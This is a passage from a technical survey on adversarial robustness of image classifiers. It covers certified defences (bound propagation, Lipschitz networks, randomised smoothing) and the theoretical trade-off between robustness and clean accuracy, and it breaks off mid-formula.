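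Suppose every image is a distance of 1 from the decision boundary and ρ = 0.25. A per-input attacker can move each image by 0.5, which causes no errors. A distribution attacker can leave three quarters of the images alone and move the rest by 1. The average squared distance moved is still 0.25, but the error rate is now 25%.

The problem over distributions still reduces to separate problems for each input. By a duality theorem, the worst expected loss equals

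min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_D[ φ_γ(x, y) ] },

where φ_γ(x, y) = max over x′ of { L(f(x′), y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² }.

The number γ sets the penalty for moving an input. In the example, each error has a loss of 1, so attacking an image adds 1 to the loss and subtracts a penalty of γ. This makes φ_γ equal to 1 − γ or zero, whichever is larger. The total, 0.25γ + max(0, 1 − γ), is lowest at γ = 1, where it equals 0.25, the same 25% error rate.

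Sinha and colleagues fix γ instead of ρ. For each training example, they use gradient ascent to find the x′ that maximises the loss minus a γ-weighted penalty for moving the example, then update the weights at x′. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, this inner problem is concave, so it has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the loss at that maximum is the true gradient of the objective. PGD training on a deep network cannot guarantee this.

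The concavity requires smooth units instead of ReLUs and a high γ, which limits the attacker to small perturbations. At larger budgets the method has no more theoretical support than PGD training. On MNIST, where all the methods reached at least 99% clean accuracy, it matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. It took 5–10 times as long as ERM.

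The method also provides a certificate, which is an upper bound on the worst expected loss over distributions within distance ρ of D. With high probability, this loss is at most the sum of γρ, the average of φ_γ on the training set, and an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate. Even if the error term were small, a user could not tell from a bound on the average loss whether the answer for a particular image is safe.

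### Propagating bounds through a network

Certifying an image requires an upper bound on the damage that any permitted perturbation can do, but an attack gives only a lower bound. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, calculate a region that contains every final-layer output the attacker could produce. If the same class has the highest score throughout the region, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction. The region also includes outputs the attacker cannot produce, so the method may fail to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

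Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to find such a region. It tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take, one layer at a time. Take an input (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, and a small network with two ReLU units and one output score:

1. The first input value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. The first unit adds the two values, so its output lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The second subtracts the second value from the first, so its output lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The ReLUs change nothing because both ranges are positive.
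3. The score is the first unit minus the second, minus 0.1. Its lower bound is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, and its upper bound is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7.

A negative score would change the prediction, so IBP cannot certify this input. But the input is safe, because the score simplifies to twice the second input value minus 0.1, which is never below 0.1. IBP cannot show this because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same inputs. It combines the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, even though the two can't occur together.

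Wong and Kolter's method tracks such linear relationships and finds the exact minimum of 0.1 here. It approximates only the ReLUs whose inputs could be either positive or negative. If the input could be anything from −1 to 1, the ReLU's graph is a bent line, and the method allows any point in the triangle between this line and the straight line joining its ends. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the method allows anything from 0 to 0.5.

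Certified training puts these bounds into the loss by replacing each difference between the correct class's score and another class's score with its lower bound. Networks trained with IBP have outperformed those trained with tighter methods, even though IBP's bounds are looser. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to IBP's loss being relatively smooth and so easier to minimise. Training also changes the network in ways that tighten the intervals.

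### The best certified accuracies

IBP training costs a great deal of clean accuracy, so recent methods mix it with adversarial training. The simplest mixture minimises

(1 − α) · (loss at the PGD perturbation) + α · (IBP upper bound on the loss).

For α below 1, this is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. A separate verifier provides the guarantee after training by splitting the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active and bounding each case. The number of cases can grow exponentially with network size, so De Palma stopped the verifier after 600 seconds per image.

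The best methods of 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the student network learns to reproduce the teacher's last-layer features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains the student's class probabilities on attacked images to match the teacher's on clean ones. The table compares both with plain IBP and with SortNet, which uses a special architecture instead of ReLUs. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, the share of test images with a correct and provably stable answer. TinyImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

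| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5%; 56.0% | 48.5%; 35.3% | 26.8%; 19.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7%; 56.9% | 54.8%; 40.4% | 25.7%; 18.2% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6%; 64.6% | 55.1%; 35.5% | 43.8%; 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2%; 65.1% | 53.7%; 35.8% | 40.1%; 28.2% |

Progress has been large at small budgets. At 8/255, the newer ReLU methods have at least about five points more clean accuracy than IBP, but hardly any more certified accuracy. Their certified accuracies are also too close to rank the methods, since De Palma's six repetitions of CC-Dist gave a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this budget.

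Students whose robustness can be verified are less accurate than their teachers. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' teacher had 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student's clean accuracy was about 20 points lower and its robust accuracy about 5 points lower, but the verifier certified 35.8% of test images. Since 36.7% were still classified correctly under AutoAttack, robustness remains undecided for less than 1% of the images. The teacher may be more robust than the student, but nobody can currently prove it.

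### Limiting the sensitivity of every layer

Another way to get a certificate is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits its sensitivity to changes in the input. For ℓ2 attacks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

If the two scores are 1.2 and 0.5 and L = 1, no change shorter than 0.49 can alter the prediction. The calculation takes a single pass through the network.

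Every standard feed-forward network without attention layers has some Lipschitz constant, but the usual estimate is the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give an estimate of 59,049, which reduces the radius in the example to less than 0.00001. Designers therefore limit each layer's constant to 1 and train the network to produce large score differences within that limit.

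Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters by updating the weight matrices while keeping them orthogonal, so each matrix preserves the length of its input. This improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and accuracy kept rising with model size. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's law, which relates smoothness to model size.

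### Randomised smoothing

The methods above depend on the structure of the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) instead builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f, however large, and certifies g. To classify an input, g runs f on many copies of it, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every input value, and returns the most common answer.

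Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

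With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 the radius is 1.16, and with 0.6 and 0.4 it is only 0.13.

This works with two classes because a perturbation can reduce class A's share of the noisy copies by only a limited amount. The copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation δ shifts the cloud. If a base classifier gives class A on 90% of the original cloud, that share falls most when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. The share after the shift is then Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is about 75% for a perturbation of length 0.3 and 50% at length 0.64, where the majority can change. Some base classifier attains this worst case, so no formula that uses only the class probabilities can certify a larger radius.

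The guarantee comes from a vote over noisy copies of the image, so the base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained it with ordinary loss on images with the same amount of noise. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of about 28, over 40 times the certified radius of 0.64.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Even if all 100,000 copies are assigned the same class, this method can certify a radius of no more than about 3.8σ. On the hardware of the time, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

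More noise allows a larger certified radius but destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3. No other certified method could handle full-size ImageNet images at the time.

Later versions remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy images, before classifying the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this approach as state of the art with off-the-shelf components. The denoised images differ from the classifier's training images, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to cope with the denoiser's worst mistakes. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

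### What a smoothing certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that when a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate can guarantee that it stays wrong for every nearby image.

The certificate also covers only ℓ2 perturbations up to the stated length. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every value by the same amount reaches an ℓ2 length of 0.64 with just under 3 brightness levels per value on a CIFAR-10 image, and with less than half a level on an ImageNet image. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations far longer than 0.64, and small rotations of the image also far exceed that length.

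An attacker may also be able to stop the system from answering. Cohen and colleagues let the classifier abstain when the vote is too close. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can nearly tie the two leading classes, so the classifier abstains even though the certificate still holds. With σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

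### Randomised classifiers

A randomised classifier draws its answer at random, for example by running f on a single noisy copy of the input, whereas smoothing uses noise to define a fixed answer. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, measure how much a perturbation changes the probabilities of the possible answers. If no perturbation of length at most a moves more than a share t of the probability from some answers to others, the adversarial error rate exceeds the clean error rate by at most t.

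With normal noise of standard deviation σ, this holds for any base classifier with

t = 2Φ(a/(2σ)) − 1.

For a = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, t is about 0.38, so an attack can raise the error rate by at most 38 percentage points. This limit applies to the counterpart of the boundary error in TRADES, and computing it requires no attack or verifier. In Pinot and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network with noise reached over 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5.

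A small gap is useful only if the classifier is accurate. A classifier that ignores its input has no gap, and adding more noise moves a network towards that extreme. Pinot and colleagues also bound the difference between training and test error, but the bound depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the inputs, and that number can be enormous for images.

### The methods compared

| Method | What training minimises | Guarantee | Main cost |
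|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Loss at the worst perturbation found | None | Several times ERM's computation; clean accuracy |
| TRADES | Clean loss plus β times the change in output under attack | None | Similar to PGD training, adjustable through β |
| Wasserstein robustness | Worst loss minus a price for moving the input | Limit on the average loss, for small shifts and smooth networks | 5–10 times ERM's training time |
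| Certified training | A mix of loss under attack and an upper bound on it | For each certified image, mostly ℓ∞ | Much clean accuracy; slow verification |
| Lipschitz networks | Ordinary or margin-based loss, with limited layer sensitivity | For each image, mostly ℓ2, in one pass | Restricted architecture |
| Randomised smoothing | Average loss on noisy images | For each certified image, ℓ2, with high probability | Many runs per image; clean accuracy |
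| Randomised classifier | Average loss on noisy images | Limit on the rise in the error rate, ℓ2 | Random answers; clean accuracy |

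## The case that robustness must cost accuracy

Most of these methods reduce clean accuracy, possibly because PGD training settles on poor solutions or because 50,000 images are too few. The strongest argument that the loss is unavoidable depends on neither explanation. A classifier cannot detect whether an input has been altered, so it must apply the same rule to clean and attacked inputs. If an attacker can erase a pattern, a robust rule must give that pattern little or no weight, even on clean inputs. Clean accuracy falls on inputs where the remaining evidence is not enough to determine the class.

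Tsipras and colleagues prove a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but they use an unusual distribution made up for the purpose. The same trade-off appears in a standard problem in statistics, telling two normal distributions apart.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose two equally common classes, +1 and −1, have inputs with 101 coordinates. Each coordinate has independent normal noise with variance 1. In class +1 the first coordinate has mean 1 and the other hundred have mean 0.1, and in class −1 all the means have the opposite sign. The attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε = 0.1 (an ℓ∞ bound).

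The sign of one weak coordinate matches the label only 54% of the time. But the hundred weak coordinates together are as informative as the strong one, because 100 × 0.1² = 1², so either the group or the strong coordinate alone gives 84.1% accuracy.

Let μ be the vector of means for class +1. The margin of a linear classifier with weights w then has mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and the attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁. With Φ for the normal distribution function,

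clean accuracy = Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖₂ ),

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ ).

The Bayes classifier uses the means as weights, so w·μ = 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 and ‖w‖₂ = √2, which gives a clean accuracy of Φ(1.414), or 92.1%. Its absolute weights sum to 11, so the attack subtracts 1.1 from each margin and lowers accuracy to a robust accuracy of Φ(0.636), or 73.8%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has a clean accuracy of 84.1% and a robust accuracy of Φ(0.9), or 81.6%.

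Classifiers between these two give the strong coordinate a weight of 1 and every weak coordinate the same smaller weight:

| Weight on each weak coordinate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| 0.02 | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| 0.05 | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 73.8% |

No linear classifier beats any of these rows on both clean and robust accuracy, but the trade-off between the two varies a great deal. Giving up the last half point of robust accuracy raises clean accuracy by almost four points, while gaining the final point of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by about five points.

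### The thresholding rule

The most robust weights follow from the formula for robust accuracy. The numerator is a sum over coordinates of wᵢμᵢ − ε|wᵢ|. Each weight should have the same sign as its mean, which turns the sum into

Σ |wᵢ| · (|μᵢ| − ε).

If |μᵢ| is below ε, any weight on that coordinate lowers the numerator, so the best weight is zero. If |μᵢ| equals ε, as it does for the weak coordinates here, a weight adds nothing to the numerator but still adds noise to the denominator, so zero is again best. For the remaining coordinates, the ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to |μᵢ| − ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The whole rule is

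wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) that it gives the most robust linear classifier. They extend it to classes of unequal size by adding a constant to the score.

The rule also shows how the loss of clean accuracy depends on the budget. With ε = 0.05 in the example, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so the weak coordinates lose half their weight but stay in use. Clean accuracy is then 91.2% and robust accuracy 85.8%, compared with 92.1% and 84.7% for the Bayes classifier. Clean accuracy falls by about one point at this budget and by eight points at twice the budget.

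### Why a better model or more data does not help

A nonlinear classifier cannot do better, as a simple attack shows. Suppose the attacker ignores the classifier and subtracts 0.1y from every coordinate. The strong coordinate now has mean 0.9y and the weak ones have mean zero. No classifier can separate the two resulting Gaussian classes with accuracy above Φ(0.9), or 81.6%. An attacker who uses knowledge of the classifier can do at least as much damage.

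So no classifier, including any deep network, can exceed 81.6% robust accuracy. The only rule that reaches this limit, ignoring differences on inputs with zero probability, is to classify by the sign of the strong coordinate, which gives 84.1% clean accuracy. No classifier can therefore have both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove more generally that linear classifiers are optimal for Gaussian data of this kind.

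These calculations use the true distribution, so they have no sampling error. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a learner with too few examples could become robust by collecting more. Here, even with unlimited data, ERM would reach 92.1% clean and 73.8% robust accuracy, while perfectly optimised adversarial training would reach 84.1% clean and 81.6% robust accuracy.

### Other norms and unequal classes

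The conflict disappears in this example if the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, so robust accuracy becomes Φ(w·μ/‖w‖₂ − ε). The same weights therefore maximise both clean and robust accuracy. The attack still causes errors, but no other classifier would make fewer under attack.

Dobriban and colleagues show that the conflict returns when one class is more common than the other. The Bayes classifier leans towards the common class when the evidence is weak. An attacker weakens the evidence, so a robust classifier has to lean further. For a class +1 that makes up a share π of the data, the optimal robust rule is

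sign( x·μ · (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) − q/2 ), with q = log((1 − π)/π).

They illustrate this with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The formula doubles the score an input needs to be assigned to the rare class, which lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. Always choosing the common class would give 80% on both measures, so most of the extra robustness comes from seldom choosing the rare class. The result holds for all classifiers, not just linear ones.

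When three classes lie along a line, the best robust classifier may never predict the middle one. An attacker can push any input out of a region narrower than 2ε, so assigning such a region to a class gets none of that class's members right under attack and only adds errors on the neighbouring classes. A slight change in the class proportions can switch the optimal classifier from predicting three classes to predicting two. Dobriban and colleagues prove this for classifiers that divide the line into intervals, and conjecture that no other classifier does better.

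### Exact curves for regression

For linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, it is possible to calculate the whole trade-off curve. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume that the true value is x·θ₀ plus normal noise with variance σ², and that the inputs are independent standard normal variables. A model with coefficients θ has the ordinary risk

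SR = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖₂².

An ℓ2 attacker can shift the prediction by ε‖θ‖₂, and does most damage by shifting it in the direction of the existing error. The squared error becomes (|error| + ε‖θ‖₂)², and its average is

AR = SR + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖₂ · √SR + ε²‖θ‖₂².

Javanmard and colleagues also divide both risks by the number of coefficients. Every point on the optimal curve comes from shrinking the true coefficients θ₀ by a common factor, θ = θ₀/(1 + γ), where γ increases with the importance given to the adversarial risk.

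In linear regression with σ = 1, ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true coefficients have an ordinary risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. Multiplying them by 0.52 gives the lowest adversarial risk, 1.76, but raises the ordinary risk to 1.23. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict here even for ℓ2 attacks and identity covariance, unlike in balanced classification. The difference arises because halving a regression model's coefficients makes its predictions too small, whereas a classifier gives the same answers after all its weights are halved.

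Javanmard and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable training budget, adversarial training can reach every point on this curve as the number of examples per coefficient grows. The remaining loss of accuracy is therefore not due to a defect in the training method.

Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, calculate similar curves for an attacker with an average budget, as in distributionally robust optimisation. In linear regression the adversarial risk is then

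AR = (√SR + ε‖θ‖₂)².

In the same example, the true coefficients now have an adversarial risk of 2.25, because the attacker can use more of the budget on inputs where the error is already large. Shrinking the coefficients to 0.42 of their true size gives the lowest achievable adversarial risk, 1.87, and an ordinary risk of 1.33. Minimising adversarial risk therefore raises ordinary risk more under this stronger attacker.

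Mehrabi and colleagues find a trade-off in two further settings. The first is Gaussian classification with linear classifiers, where the trade-off depends on the budget, the norm and the correlations between features, and vanishes for the ℓ2 norm. The second is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, which they analyse using an approximation to the adversarial risk that is accurate only for small budgets.

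### Linear transformers with unlimited data

The ℓ2 exemption in classification requires the noise to be equally large in every direction that separates the classes. Kumano proves that the exemption otherwise fails for linear transformers, simplified networks that learn a new Gaussian task from labelled examples in their input. Even with infinitely many training tasks and examples per task, an adversarially trained linear transformer has a higher clean error than the Bayes classifier, by a fixed amount C > 0.

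The theorem has these conditions:

- The attacker has an ℓ2 budget that is above zero but too small to cancel the difference between the class means.
- The directions that separate the classes have at least two different noise levels. With a single noise level, as in identity covariance, C is zero.
- The transformer has at least as many layers as there are such noise levels.
- The loss is smooth, convex and decreasing, like the logistic loss, and training finds its true minimum.

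The proof uses the fact that the most robust weights are set as if every feature were noisier than it is, by the same amount. This affects the weight of a quiet feature much more than that of a noisy one, so the robust weights point in a different direction from those of the Bayes classifier. The difference lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points in the earlier example with one clear feature and one faint, quiet feature.

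The theorem doesn't give C a minimum size, and C may be negligible for some distributions. Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class tasks built from photographs and tested them on classes absent from training. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is within the variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These networks had limited data, so the experiment cannot show that they would still lose accuracy with unlimited data.

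### More examples, larger cost

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet, with and without ℓ2 attacks, and compared their accuracy on clean test images. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks did worse than the standard ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if adversarial training lost accuracy only because of a shortage of data. The pattern was similar for ℓ∞ attacks. On the full datasets, stronger attacks during training lowered clean accuracy, even when the training batches also contained clean images.

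Tsipras and colleagues explain the early benefit as a form of data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of images. Training on attacked images makes the network ignore small changes that are irrelevant to the label, which helps when it has too few examples to learn this otherwise. With more data, the network can learn faint patterns that predict the label, but adversarial training stops it from using them.

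The Gaussian example behaves similarly. Suppose a learner estimates the weights by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging. With 10 examples, the noise in the hundred weak weights swamps their signal, and clean accuracy is typically about 72%. Ignoring the weak coordinates would give 84%. The two approaches are equally accurate at about 50 examples, and with 1,000 the learner that uses every coordinate reaches almost 92%.

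Javanmard and colleagues derive a similar pattern for regression. When there are fewer examples than coefficients, moderate adversarial training lowers the ordinary risk. With ten examples per coefficient, it barely lowers the risk at small budgets and soon raises it as the budget grows.

This pattern is not universal. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that extra data can drive robust and standard models further apart. Dobriban and colleagues measured a related gap, between a robust classifier's error with and without an attack, in simulations with five-dimensional Gaussian data. As the sample grew, this gap stayed large under a linear loss but shrank under the hinge loss.

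The image experiments also can't test training sets larger than the available datasets. Work by Schmidt and colleagues suggests that learning robust features may take far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If so, standard training would benefit from additional data first, and adversarial training might catch up only with much more. The experiments are good evidence that the accuracy gap between the two methods doesn't shrink steadily as data is added, but weak evidence about whether it would persist with infinite data.

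### Models that ignore too much

Robustness can also cause errors when a small change to the input alters the true label. If the model keeps its old answer, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call the changed input an invariance adversarial example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where the model's answer changes but the true label does not.

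The argument is that no single perturbation budget avoids two kinds of error. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into a member of another class. Norms measure similarity only crudely, so some other image may be further than ε* from x and still belong to the same class. A model that is robust only up to ε* may misclassify that image. A model that is robust beyond ε* must wrongly give the nearby image from the other class the same label as x.

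A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images in the first place. If every image were closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another, a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known example and never be wrong.

They tested the argument on MNIST, the only image dataset on which models were robust at large budgets. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the digit within the budget. They also made some of the changes by hand. An attack counted as a success if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit:

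| ℓ∞ budget | Automated changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published model had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the altered digits within that budget, it agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automated changes and only 12% of the handmade ones, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The certificate was mathematically correct, but for many digits it guaranteed the wrong answer. If this sample is typical, even the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is too large for about a quarter of the digits.

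Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem partly to "overly robust" features, which predict the label within a dataset but not in the wider task. They suggest that data augmentation might reduce both kinds of error. They expect the same conflict on harder image tasks once models become robust enough. At present, this conflict does little to explain the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a perturbation small enough that people still see the same object.

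### What the proofs assume

Some of these results cover only a restricted family of models. The regression curves compare linear predictors with one another, so a nonlinear predictor might achieve a better balance. Javanmard and colleagues describe their curve as a limit on any algorithm, but the algorithm must return a linear predictor. The random-feature result applies only to networks of that form, which may be unable to represent the best robust function. The restriction does not weaken the result for balanced Gaussian classification, where the best robust classifier of any kind is linear, or Kumano's theorem, where the transformer attains the lowest possible robust error.

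The more important assumption is that the classes overlap. In the Gaussian example, even the Bayes classifier gets 7.9% of clean inputs wrong, because those inputs look more like the other class. The weak coordinates improve accuracy only because the strong one often leaves the class uncertain. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust feature is wrong 5% of the time, and if it were never wrong, their theorem would impose no limit.

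The loss of clean accuracy shrinks quickly as the overlap decreases. Suppose we triple all the means in the Gaussian example and the attacker's budget, but keep the noise the same. The Bayes classifier now has 99.999% clean accuracy and 97.2% robust accuracy, while the most robust classifier has 99.87% and 99.65%. The most robust classifier still ignores all hundred weak coordinates, but this lowers its clean accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with eight points before.

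If no two inputs from different classes were within 2ε of each other, a classifier could be robust without losing accuracy. It could give every point within ε of a class that class's label, and no point would need two labels. Gaussian classes never meet this condition because their tails extend indefinitely. Photographs of frogs and trucks might meet it, but we can't tell whether they do from a proof about Gaussian data.

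## The case that the accuracy cost can be avoided

The main proofs that robustness must reduce accuracy assume that the classes overlap. That assumption is doubtful for photographs, since people can usually tell a frog from a truck even after every colour value has changed by eight levels. If the classes are well separated, the accuracy lost in adversarial training must come from something researchers can change, such as the amount of data, the type of model or the objective.

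### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image of another class by ℓ∞ distance. The table compares the smallest distances with twice the usual budget, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class version of ImageNet.

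| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Two images can be changed into the same image only if they start within 2ε of each other. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is about 0.06, but even the closest two images with different labels differ by 0.21, or 54 brightness levels, in some colour value. Yang and colleagues left out a few bad examples, including three pairs of identical images in Restricted ImageNet that had different labels.

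These distances are weaker evidence than they seem. The ℓ∞ distance measures only the largest difference in any colour value, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere. The nearest image in a sample may also be much further away than the nearest possible image of another class. MNIST digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart in the training set, yet Tramèr and colleagues turned about a quarter of their test digits into different ones, as judged by people, with changes of at most 0.3. This shows that sampled images can be far apart even when the classes, as people see them, are close. It doesn't strictly refute the claim that MNIST's classes are separate, because the altered digits may never occur in MNIST itself.

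### A smooth classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that such data always have a classifier that is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r. It gives each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and chooses the class with the lowest score.

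An image of a frog has a score of 0 for "frog" and at least 2 for every other class. Moving an input by a distance s changes each score by at most s/r, so the scores are locally smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. After any change smaller than r, the image's "frog" score is still below 1 and its other scores are above 1, so the answer stays the same. If CIFAR-10 as a whole were as well separated as its training images, r would be 0.106, and the usual budget could reduce a frog's lead from 2 to no less than about 1.4.

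The theorem doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their model overlap. Yang and colleagues argue that separation is the more realistic assumption for images and conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic.

### From existence to training

To compute these scores, a learner would need the distance to the nearest possible frog image, including images that nobody has taken. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 frog images for training. If the classifier measures distance only to the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the training image nearest to a new frog image may well show a truck. Prach and Lampert constructed tasks that have well-separated classes and perfectly robust classifiers, but no learner can find those classifiers from its training examples.

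Yang and colleagues also trained standard networks on the CIFAR-10 test images themselves, and reached 99.99% accuracy on attacked versions of those images. This shows that an ordinary architecture can represent a function that is robust on those images. The result is weak evidence about new images, since a large enough network could memorise the answers.

Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, it classified 83.5% of clean images and 43.5% of attacked ones correctly, while a network with standard training reached 93.8% on clean images. They infer that current methods fail to generalise, not that accuracy and robustness conflict. But high training accuracy does not rule out a conflict, because a network can memorise its training images even if robust patterns alone would not identify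 new ones.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, gave mixed results. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy for TRADES but slightly lowered it for PGD training.

### Correct labels that raise the error

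Adversarial training adds altered examples with correct labels. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that these examples can make a model worse when data are limited, even if a perfect robust model exists. They study linear regression without noise, where the true coefficients give zero error with or without an attack. When several sets of coefficients fit the training data, the learner picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

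Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with the value 1. The learner picks the shortest coefficients that fit, which are (0, 0, 1). If we add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 1, the learner picks (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first coefficient is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was right, is too high by 0.5. If the first input value has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

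In general, the extra examples reduce the test error by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv,

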